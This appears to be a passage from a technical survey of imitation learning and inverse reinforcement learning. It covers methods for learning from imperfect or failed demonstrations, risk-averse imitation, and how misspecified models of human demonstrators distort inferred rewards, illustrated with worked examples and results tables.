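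The new reward is never negative, so the learner still gains reward by staying alive. The robot simulations had a fixed length, which removes this bias, but the games had no fixed length. The formula doesn't correspond to any standard divergence, so no theorem establishes what a learner trained on it will converge to. The search selected formulas by how closely the learner imitated a trained program, and Chirra and colleagues did not test human demonstrations or whether the formula helps recover the expert's reward.

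## Training on imperfect demonstrations

Some of the human demonstrations in Orsini and colleagues' study were probably failures, and most real datasets contain some failed demonstrations. Adversarial imitation labels every demonstration "expert", so it also rewards the learner for resembling the failures.

### Why the discriminator rewards mistakes

Suppose that one third of the recorded drivers stop at a stop sign and two thirds roll through it, and the learner currently stops half the time. The best discriminator gives stopping D = (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40 and rolling through D = (2/3)/(2/3 + 1/2) = 0.57. The higher value for rolling through is correct, because the recorded drivers do it more often than the learner does. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.51 for stopping and 0.85 for rolling through, so the learner stops less often until it rolls through two thirds of the time, as the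 recorded drivers do.

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained GAIL on a mixture of good and flawed demonstrations and tested whether its discriminator could tell them apart. The discriminator classified nearly all the good demonstrations as "expert", but also most of the flawed ones.

A reward extracted with AIRL has the same fault. At AIRL's optimum, f is the log of the demonstrators' policy, which is log(1/3) = −1.10 for stopping and log(2/3) = −0.41 for rolling through, so the learned reward is higher for the mistake. If only 20 per cent of drivers rolled through, f would be 1.39 higher for stopping, and an agent that maximised it without an entropy bonus would always stop. The maximum causal entropy model can therefore correct occasional lapses, but not mistakes that most demonstrators make.

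### Confidence labels on a fifth of the data

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proposed asking people to judge some of the recordings, since judging is often easier than performing. For example, a basketball fan can recognise a bad pass without being able to play professionally.

They assume that a share α of the demonstration data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. Write x for a state-action pair, p for the distribution of the whole mixture, and p_opt and p_non for its good and flawed parts:

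p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x).

A *confidence score* c(x) is the probability that a state-action pair x came from the optimal policy. If p(x) is the distribution of pairs in the mixed demonstrations and α is the fraction that came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives p_opt(x) = c(x)p(x)/α. Weighting each pair by c(x)/α therefore makes the mixture match the optimal policy's distribution.

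The first method, *two-step importance weighting imitation learning* (2IWIL), uses this weight in GAIL's objective. Its discriminator maximises

E_demo[(c(x)/α) log D(x)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(x))].

Only a fraction of the pairs have labels, so 2IWIL first trains a classifier g to predict the missing scores. With a loss ℓ that is small when g(x) is large and positive, the classifier minimises

E_labelled[c(ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − β)ℓ(−g)] + E_unlabelled[βℓ(−g)].

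The unlabelled term treats every pair as flawed, and the labelled term corrects for this on average. Together they give an unbiased estimate of the loss for classifying pairs as good or flawed, for any β. A suitable β reduces the estimate's variance, and Wu and colleagues set it to the unlabelled share of the data.

Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation step. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting them. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds flawed data to the learner's side instead, so that the discriminator compares p with αp_learner + (1 − α)p_non. These two mixtures are equal only if the learner's behaviour equals p_opt. The discriminator maximises

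E_demo[log D(x)] + α E_learner[log(1 − D(x))] + E_labelled[(1 − c(x)) log(1 − D(x))],

where the last term supplies the flawed data. At the stop sign, with perfect labels and a learner that stops half the time, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | D, stopping | D, rolling through | Reward, stopping | Reward, rolling through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 2IWIL | 0.67 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
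| IC-GAIL | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.59 |

Both new methods favour stopping, but IC-GAIL does so by a smaller margin because the learner contributes only a third of the data on its side. When the learner's share, α, is small, the reward becomes almost constant and learning slows, so Wu and colleagues raised α to at least 0.7 in their experiments.

This change undermines the guarantee. With α = 1/3, the two sides now match when about 52 per cent of the learner's behaviour is flawed, so a perfectly trained learner would still roll through more than half the stop signs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is biased but report that IC-GAIL still came close to the optimal policy in four of five simulated robot tasks, a result the theory does not explain.

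The demonstrations in these tasks came in equal amounts from a fully trained program and two earlier versions of it, and 20 per cent of the pairs had confidence scores. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat GAIL trained on the same pairs by a large margin. Training on only the labelled pairs, with weights, was not enough. It scored about 0.2 on a two-legged walker and at least 0.4 on the other tasks, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. The new methods also gained least on the walker. 2IWIL learned faster than IC-GAIL, but IC-GAIL usually ended with the better policy.

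The labels were probably better than people would provide, because Wu and colleagues generated them with a classifier trained on the demonstrations. Adding random noise to the labels reduced performance only slightly on the simulated ant, but human judges may also share a consistent bias, which random noise does not reproduce.

### Relying on a good majority

Labels are unnecessary if most of the demonstrations are good. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama split the demonstrations into two halves and train a classifier on each. Each classifier picks out the state-action pairs in its own half that look least like expert behaviour, and the other classifier then trains on them as examples of bad behaviour. This exchange, called *co-training*, makes it harder for a classifier to reinforce its own errors.

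The method also uses a *symmetric* loss, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Suppose a share α of the "expert" data is good and a share κ of the "non-expert" data is good too. The classifier's total loss then simplifies to

(α − κ) × (loss for telling good from bad) + constant.

Wrong labels weaken the signal but don't change which classifier is best, provided that α is greater than κ. The non-expert data weight the learner's behaviour and the rejected demonstrations equally, so κ rises towards 1/2 as the learner approaches expert behaviour. The method therefore needs α above 1/2. If too few of the demonstrations are good, α falls below κ, and the best classifier labels good behaviour as bad and bad behaviour as good.

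Wang and colleagues wanted a method that works without a majority. Theirs, called UID, treats the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture and subtracts the part that resembles the learner's current behaviour. The discriminator maximises

min{0, E_demo[log D] − α E_learner[log D]} + α E_learner[log(1 − D)],

where α is now the assumed share that resembles the learner. Early in training the learner is poor and resembles the flawed demonstrations, so what remains after the subtraction is mostly good.

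However, this protection is temporary. Wang and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the learner matches the whole mixture, including the flawed demonstrations, as in GAIL. They present the training process as a curriculum that starts with the best examples. In their experiments, the discriminator separated good from flawed demonstrations, but its accuracy on the good ones fell as training went on.

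UID outperformed GAIL on the ant as the share of good demonstrations fell from a half to a sixth. Across three robots and two kinds of flawed data, its advantage over GAIL was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in four of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tested five methods on ten human demonstrations of a robot arm fitting nuts onto pegs. They counted only three of the demonstrations as optimal, and UID performed best.

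### Learning from rankings

All these methods try to find and copy the good part of the data, so they are unlikely to outperform it. Syed and Schapire's learner could beat its demonstrator because the designer specified whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. A ranking of the demonstrations gives similar information about what makes behavior better.

T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward from ranked trajectories. If R(τ) is the total learned reward of trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i as

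exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

T-REX fits the reward to make the given rankings as probable as possible, then trains a policy to maximize that reward. It needs no record of the demonstrators' actions. On a simulated half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, its policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every quality level tested.

Suppose T-REX is given three recordings of a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked by speed. A reward proportional to speed fits the ranking and encourages the robot to run at 4, but a reward that peaks at 3 fits it equally well. T-REX succeeds when its neural network happens to extend the trend correctly beyond the demonstrations, which the rankings cannot guarantee.

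Brown and colleagues removed the need for human rankings. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions. It assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse, so it ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noisy and passes them to T-REX.

D-REX's assumption that noise makes performance worse is reasonable for a clumsy demonstrator with the right goal, but it fails for one with the wrong goal, such as Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible. Noise would probably make that driver hit fewer cars, so D-REX would rank the noisy drives lower and learn a reward for collisions.

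### Correcting an AIRL reward with noise

*Self-supervised reward regression* (SSRR) combines D-REX's noise injection with AIRL. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue that ordinary probabilistic IRL can recover the right reward from slightly flawed demonstrations, but generally cannot produce a policy much better than the demonstrations when they are poor. They also found that rewards built from a cloned policy, as in D-REX, were brittle when the learner reached unfamiliar states.

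SSRR has four steps.

1. Run AIRL on the flawed demonstrations to get a first policy and a first reward.
2. Add different amounts of noise η to the policy's actions, and score the resulting trajectories with the first reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve σ(η) to these scores, as a smooth estimate of how performance falls with noise.
4. Train a new reward network r_θ so that its total over each trajectory matches the curve, by minimising E[(Σ r_θ(s,a) − σ(η))²], and train the final policy on it.

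The curve helps because AIRL's reward can be wrong about individual trajectories and still show the right trend on average. Suppose the average scores at five increasing noise levels are 100, 95, 60, 20 and 10. A ranking records only that each level is worse than the one before. The curve also records that the first increase in noise lowered the score by only 5 and the second by 35, which helps in training the new reward to reflect what the noise made worse.

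In simulated robot tasks, SSRR's policies improved on the demonstrations by about 200 per cent, and its rewards had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay also used SSRR to teach a real robot a topspin stroke in table tennis. The robot returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the human demonstrator and with 40 per cent more topspin.

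However, noise can be an unreliable way to produce bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that its effect depends on whether it hits a critical moment, and that it may not produce the full range of bad behaviour. They tried more systematic ways of degrading the policy, and the learned rewards matched the true reward at least as well as those of a leading earlier method.

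SSRR also depends on an initial policy good enough that its performance can still get worse. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested SSRR on much poorer data. One fifth of their demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from four weaker ones, some worse than random. They ranked 10 of the 200 trajectories for the methods that needed extra information.

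Their own method, CAIL, builds on AIRL. It gives every state-action pair in the demonstrations an adjustable weight and trains AIRL on the weighted data. It then checks whether AIRL's reward puts the ranked trajectories in the right order, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The table gives the average returns (higher is better) on two tasks, moving a simulated arm to a target and making the ant run.

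| Method | Extra information | Arm | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | −60.9 | 998 |
| AIRL | None | −25.9 | 3,016 |
| IC-GAIL | Confidence guessed from ranks | −55.4 | 1,526 |
| 2IWIL, built on AIRL | Confidence guessed from ranks | −23.1 | 3,474 |
| T-REX | Ranks | −66.4 | −1,868 |
| D-REX | Noise | −78.1 | −2,468 |
| SSRR | Noise | −70.0 | −105 |
| CAIL | Ranks | −7.8 | 3,826 |
| Optimal policy | – | −4.3 | 4,787 |

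SSRR starts from AIRL but did far worse than AIRL alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding noise to behaviour that is already worse than random need not make it worse, so the automatic rankings can be wrong. The test also disadvantaged several other methods. Wu and colleagues' methods had to use evenly spaced guesses instead of real confidence scores, and T-REX had only ten ranked trajectories. With all 200 trajectories ranked, T-REX improved to −27.2 on the arm. CAIL scored about −8 even with only two ranked, which suggests that a small amount of ranking information is more useful for selecting demonstrations than for determining a whole reward. CAIL's advantage over 2IWIL on the ant was not statistically significant.

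Zhang and colleagues also removed the optimal demonstrations from the ant task. AIRL's score rose and then fell. They suggest that AIRL first learned the useful moves in the data and later settled at the average quality of the demonstrations.

### Several demonstrators of unknown skill

In *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues instead used information about who made each recording. They simulated six demonstrators, each contributing 5,000 state-action pairs drawn from the same two policies, one good and one flawed. In the first test, the share of pairs from the good policy ranged from 10 per cent for the worst demonstrator to 90 per cent for the best, averaging 50 per cent. In the second, it ranged from 5 to 15 per cent, averaging 10 per cent.

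| Task | Good data | Average of the data | GAIL | Co-training | Pan and colleagues | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 4,016 | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Half-cheetah | 50% | 9,989 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 191 | 77 | 29 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 50% | 3,097 | 949 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,816 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
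| Half-cheetah | 10% | 5,222 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 71 | 37 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 10% | 1,063 | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Training on mixed data pulled GAIL's score below the average of that data in all eight cases. On the ant task with half the data good, it scored 1,387, barely more than the flawed policy's 1,266. Co-training did worse than GAIL in five of the eight cases, as expected when its majority assumption fails.

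Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, first learns to score how likely each pair is to be good. It trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced a pair. In the first test, the best demonstrator produces 30 per cent of the good pairs and about 3 per cent of the flawed ones, and these figures are reversed for the worst demonstrator, so the classifier's guesses carry information about quality. The method starts with random estimates of each demonstrator's skill and uses them to train the scoring model. It then counts how many of each demonstrator's pairs score above 0.5, updates the skill estimates and repeats.

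This procedure can separate two kinds of behaviour but does not establish which is good, so a person has to check a few pairs and reverse the scores if they are backwards. Pan and colleagues used five checks, but a single check worked about as well.

In the second stage, the learner practises in the environment with the score as its reward. The method keeps training the scoring model on relabelled data, with the learner's own behaviour as negative examples and the top-scoring demonstrations as positive ones. This mattered most when good data were rare. In the second test, between 43 and 79 per cent of the pairs that the first stage marked as good were actually good, depending on the task. The second stage raised this to between 88 and almost 100 per cent. Without the relabelling, the ant's score in that test fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

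Pan and colleagues set the number of top-scoring demonstrations to match the true share of good data, which a user would not know. Setting it to 20 per cent when the true share was 10 per cent reduced the ant's score to 1,757, while setting it to 5 per cent made almost no difference, so a low guess is much safer. The simulated demonstrators also had the same good and flawed behaviours and differed only in the proportions. Real people have their own styles, so a classifier that learns to recognise individual people may be detecting their style rather than their skill.

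### Critiques in words

A learner can tell from a score that an action was bad, but not what to do instead. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the score with a short text about each state-action pair. The text describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the robot should move.

The method is not adversarial and does not practise in the environment. A small language model learns to produce these texts from the states and actions in a mixed dataset. Yang and colleagues then freeze it and use it to train a policy on a smaller set of expert demonstrations. Besides copying the expert's actions, the policy has to choose actions for which the language model would give the expert's text a high probability. The penalty is

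max(0, L_policy − L_expert),

where L is the average negative log-probability of the expert's text, given the policy's action or the expert's own. Once the policy's actions fit the text as well as the expert's, the penalty is zero.

On a task where a robot arm closes a box, adding critiques to behaviour cloning raised the success rate from 54.8 to 80.4 per cent. Reducing the critiques to a single number gave only 63.6 per cent, but replacing the three parts of the text with three categories gave 82.0 per cent. For behaviour cloning, then, the gain came from having several kinds of feedback rather than from natural language. With diffusion policies, the text did somewhat better than the categories on most tasks.

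Yang and colleagues also tried the method without a clean set of expert demonstrations. They selected stretches of behaviour that the critiques rated as good, and only a third of the selected data came from experts. On the box task, cloning from this data succeeded in 50.0 per cent of trials without critiques and 71.3 per cent with them.

The researchers produced the critiques from rules they wrote for each task, using measurements such as the distance to an object. Writing rules to judge every action is much of the work of writing a reward, which imitation was supposed to avoid. When the labels came instead from o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, cloning succeeded in 55.2 per cent of trials, about the same as with no critiques. The model's advice about movement agreed with the rules only 18.8 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, and using a larger language model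 to learn the texts already helped.

### Rare disasters

Demonstrations can also be misleading because of what they leave out. If an expert driver has a serious accident on 1 per cent of drives, there is a 78 per cent chance that 25 recorded drives will contain no accident. The learner then has no example of how an accident begins or how to recover from a near miss.

Average performance can hide rare bad outcomes. Suppose one driver gets a penalty of 10 on every drive, while another gets 5 on 99 drives out of 100 and 505 on the remaining one. Both average 10. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1 per cent of drives, CVaR is 10 for the first driver and 505 for the second.

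If the expert's policy depended only on the current state, exactly matching its full occupancy measure would prevent this, because the learner would then have the same policy. Approximate matching can still allow disasters. A learner that copies the expert on 99 per cent of runs and spends the other 1 per cent doing something the expert never does has a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert of only about 0.0035, half a per cent of the maximum.

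Santara and colleagues made an early attempt to fix this in *RAIL* (risk-averse imitation learning, 2017). They added CVaR to GAIL's objective, so that training penalised the policy's worst runs as well as its average performance. On several standard control tasks, the resulting policies had less tail risk than GAIL's. But the method can only respond to disasters that happen during training, so it could easily miss one that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

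RAIL reduces risk whatever the expert's attitude to it. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) instead aimed to do at least as well as the expert on a combination of average cost and CVaR, which imitation based on averages alone cannot guarantee. This requires estimating the expert's worst outcomes, which is difficult with 25 recordings because the worst 1 per cent amounts to only a quarter of one drive.

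## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Selecting or reweighting demonstrations helps when some are better than others. A different problem arises when a person doesn't choose actions by the rule the algorithm assumes. AIRL assumes a maximum causal entropy model, so it treats every log-probability as a preference. If someone often takes an action for another reason, AIRL still infers that they value that action.

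### Slips and habits

The earlier world with two states, where γ is 0.9 and state 2 has the higher reward, shows how large the error can be. Under the model, the log-odds of heading for state 2 are 0.9 times the gap between the two rewards. If p is the share of moves towards state 2, AIRL therefore recovers

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) / 0.9.

An expert who fits the model and has a true gap of 1 has p = 0.711, and the formula gives back 1. Suppose instead that half of this expert's moves are random slips. Then p = 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.606, and the formula gives a gap of 0.48. If the expert still wants to be in state 2 but moves the wrong way 71.1 per cent of the time out of old habit, then p = 0.289 and the formula gives −1, the reverse of the true reward. In both cases, more recordings would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

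The last two columns of the table give the average true reward per step for a learner that copies the expert and for one that maximises the recovered reward without an entropy bonus.

| Expert | p | Recovered gap | Copying | Maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 0.711 | 1 | 0.711 | 1 |
| Half the moves are slips | 0.606 | 0.48 | 0.606 | 1 |
| Habit | 0.289 | −1 | 0.289 | 0 |

As with the drivers at the stop sign, maximising the inferred reward corrects the slips but makes the habit permanent. An imitator copies both faults unchanged. The slips can still do harm when the learner must weigh the inferred reward against something else. If each step in state 2 carried a known penalty of 0.6, state 2 would still be preferable under the true reward but not under the inferred one.

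The mistake does not show up as a poor fit. Even a state-only reward, which cannot explain every policy, fits the habitual expert perfectly because the habit applies in both states.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the assumed model are harmless. They define a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The algorithm assumes the model f, but the demonstrator follows another function g. The algorithm therefore observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is *robust* to g if every such R is equivalent to R*, if assuming f recovers an equivalent reward when f is correct, and if f can produce every policy that g can.

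"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β only |
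| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong entropy weight only |

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally. An algorithm based on this model would handle the expert who slips half the time, because that expert still takes the best action most often, but it would not handle the expert with the habit.

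AIRL lacks this tolerance because the causal entropy model counts future freedom of choice as a benefit. Suppose a person chooses between door A, which leads to a single exit, and door B, which leads to a hall with five identical exits. B is worth 1 more to them, and they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so they pick B 73 per cent of the time. Ignoring discounting, the causal entropy model adds log 5 = 1.61 to the value of B for the choice of exits. The observed log-odds are only 1, so AIRL infers that B itself is worth 0.61 less than A to the person, when they actually prefer B.

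### Slightly wrong policies, discount factors and dynamics

The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the inferred reward can be. Its distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance limits the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. A model of the demonstrator is ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

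They proved three negative results, each of which covers both the Boltzmann and the causal entropy models.

- **A slightly wrong policy.** No continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error in the policy. In the two-state world, a gap of 0.02 gives p = 0.5045 and a gap of −0.02 gives p = 0.4955, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the reward. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help in general, because shaping can make the numbers large while leaving the real preference tiny.
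- **A slightly wrong discount factor.** No guarantee below 0.5 is possible, except where actions have no effect on the next state. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or pass through a café. Add 900 to the reward for entering the café and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an algorithm that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the altered reward from the original. If the traveller's discount factor is really 0.89, the changes add 900 − 890 = 10 to the café route, which could easily make it the better one.
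- **Slightly wrong dynamics.** Again, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. On a slippery floor, say, stepping right takes a robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, but so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the robot only moves straight, the first reward favours stepping right and the second penalises it.

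Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. These large errors are worst cases, though, and the café example requires rewards in the hundreds that almost cancel. With a state-only reward in the two-state world, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 changes the recovered gap only from 1 to 0.99. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among the candidates.

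None of the three results seriously undermines a method that only imitates. A small error in the policy causes only a small error in the copy, and behaviour cloning uses neither a discount factor nor a model of the dynamics.

### Wrong assumptions about actions and information

An algorithm can also be wrong about what a person can do or what they know. In a 2017 essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knows everything relevant would infer that they wanted a walk. It might also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. If it wrongly assumes that a person could have taken some action, it may infer that they strongly disliked that action.

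Their main worked example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because finishing early is slightly better. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes optimal choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to Alice than the effort. When she does the task, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its starting value. A model that also allows *hyperbolic discounting*, a disproportionate pull towards immediate rewards, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

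An imitator would copy the walk to the closed café and the wait until the last day, but it would also finish the task. An assistant that acted on the inferred reward might cancel the task on day six.

Other difficulties affect both approaches. Steinhardt and Evans point out that imitation from video, like IRL, requires recognising which actions people take. Imitation also has to handle the many human actions that a machine cannot perform. But only IRL has to decide what an action reveals about someone's values. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, an imitator needs to know only that the pilot did so.

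Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the inferred values are right. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring jobs predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the real goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily be less accurate.

### Separating a planner from its reward

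Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot determine both a person's biases and their reward, even if the algorithm knows exactly what the person would do in every state. If they are right, inferring the two together from behaviour would not be enough to avoid these mistakes.

They describe a person as a reward R paired with a *planner* p, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, since the planner could ignore the reward and always output π. The habitual expert in the two-state world might want state 1 and pursue it sensibly, want state 2 and usually go the wrong way, or want nothing at all. Watching the person in more environments can remove the ambiguity that shaping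 leaves, but it won't necessarily show which compatible pair is correct.

The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue as follows.

1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
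2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. Degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. A reasonable pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably more complex.

They add that reversing the signs of both parts, so that the person tries to minimise the opposite reward, gives an explanation about as simple as the original. We therefore cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

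Mindermann and Armstrong prove the first three steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is also the easiest to fix, by assuming that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. They call such assumptions *normative* because observation alone cannot supply them. The argument shows that AIRL needs a normative assumption. AIRL already makes one by adopting the causal entropy model, and the argument doesn't show that this one is wrong.

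Christiano had posed a similar challenge in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers it wide open. Better prediction does not solve it, because a perfect model of human behaviour also reproduces the mistakes. To do better than the person, a system has to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair".

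He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that the same is true of designing a city or running a company. The argument is not an objection to using imitation to match people, because an imitator never has to separate their mistakes from their goals. For the same reason, imitation offers no way to surpass them.

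### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the most direct reply to the pessimistic results, though they begin with a pessimistic result of their own. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model in every state but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The demonstrator's behaviour differs from the model's at exactly the recorded actions, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

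Their positive result requires that the log-probability of every action curves downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. This must hold for both the demonstrator and the assumed model. If one set of parameters fits best, then

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between demonstrator and model.

An error in the model then causes at most a proportionate error in the reward, and improving the model tightens the bound.

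The theorem applies to the habitual expert but still allows a complete reversal. If the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, both the expert and the model meet the condition with c ≈ 0.17. The divergence between them is 0.38, so the bound on the squared error is about 4.6, and the actual squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4. The bound is this high because such a strong habit is a large error in the model. The expert who slips half the time fails the condition, even though the resulting error is much milder.

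Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of particular biases. If the discount factor is wrong, the divergence is at most proportional to the error, but the constant is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, while the actual divergence in the two-state world is about 0.00001.

Their experimental results were more encouraging than these constants. They simulated demonstrators in three gridworlds who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and demonstrators in the game Lunar Lander who misjudged engine power or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

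They then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from these games to represent human behaviour and tried to infer where the players wanted to land. They started with a near-optimal model of the player and gradually mixed in more of the cloned policy. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the model got closer to the cloned policy.

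This is useful evidence that real human errors need not be the adversarial kind. But the reward had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and the mixing procedure moved the model straight towards the correct one, a direction that someone improving a model of human behaviour would not know. Skalse and Abate also object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The two sets of results are compatible because small errors can be disastrous when almost any reward is possible, but fairly harmless when the designer has already narrowed the reward to a few well-chosen parameters.

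### Learning the bias from other tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, with enough prior knowledge to get around the impossibility result. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward is known in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

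The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in random gridworlds, including procrastinators and agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without random noise. A neural network represented the planner. When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, the method trained the network on those tasks and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

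| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from a near-optimal start | Exact planner, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Procrastinator, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

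Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighed this benefit, because an exact planner did better even with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator. The exact planner did do better on noise-free demonstrators, but it failed badly on several noisy ones and did much worse on average.

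Without the near-optimal start, joint training earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, it predicted actions in new gridworlds more accurately than the version with that start, at 72.4 per cent against 63.6. Christiano, Steinhardt and Evans warned of this failure, in which a model can predict people's actions while being badly wrong about what they want.

A demonstrator's bias can even make the reward easier to infer, if the designer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the designer can't tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,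 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues also found in experiments that wrong models of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve.

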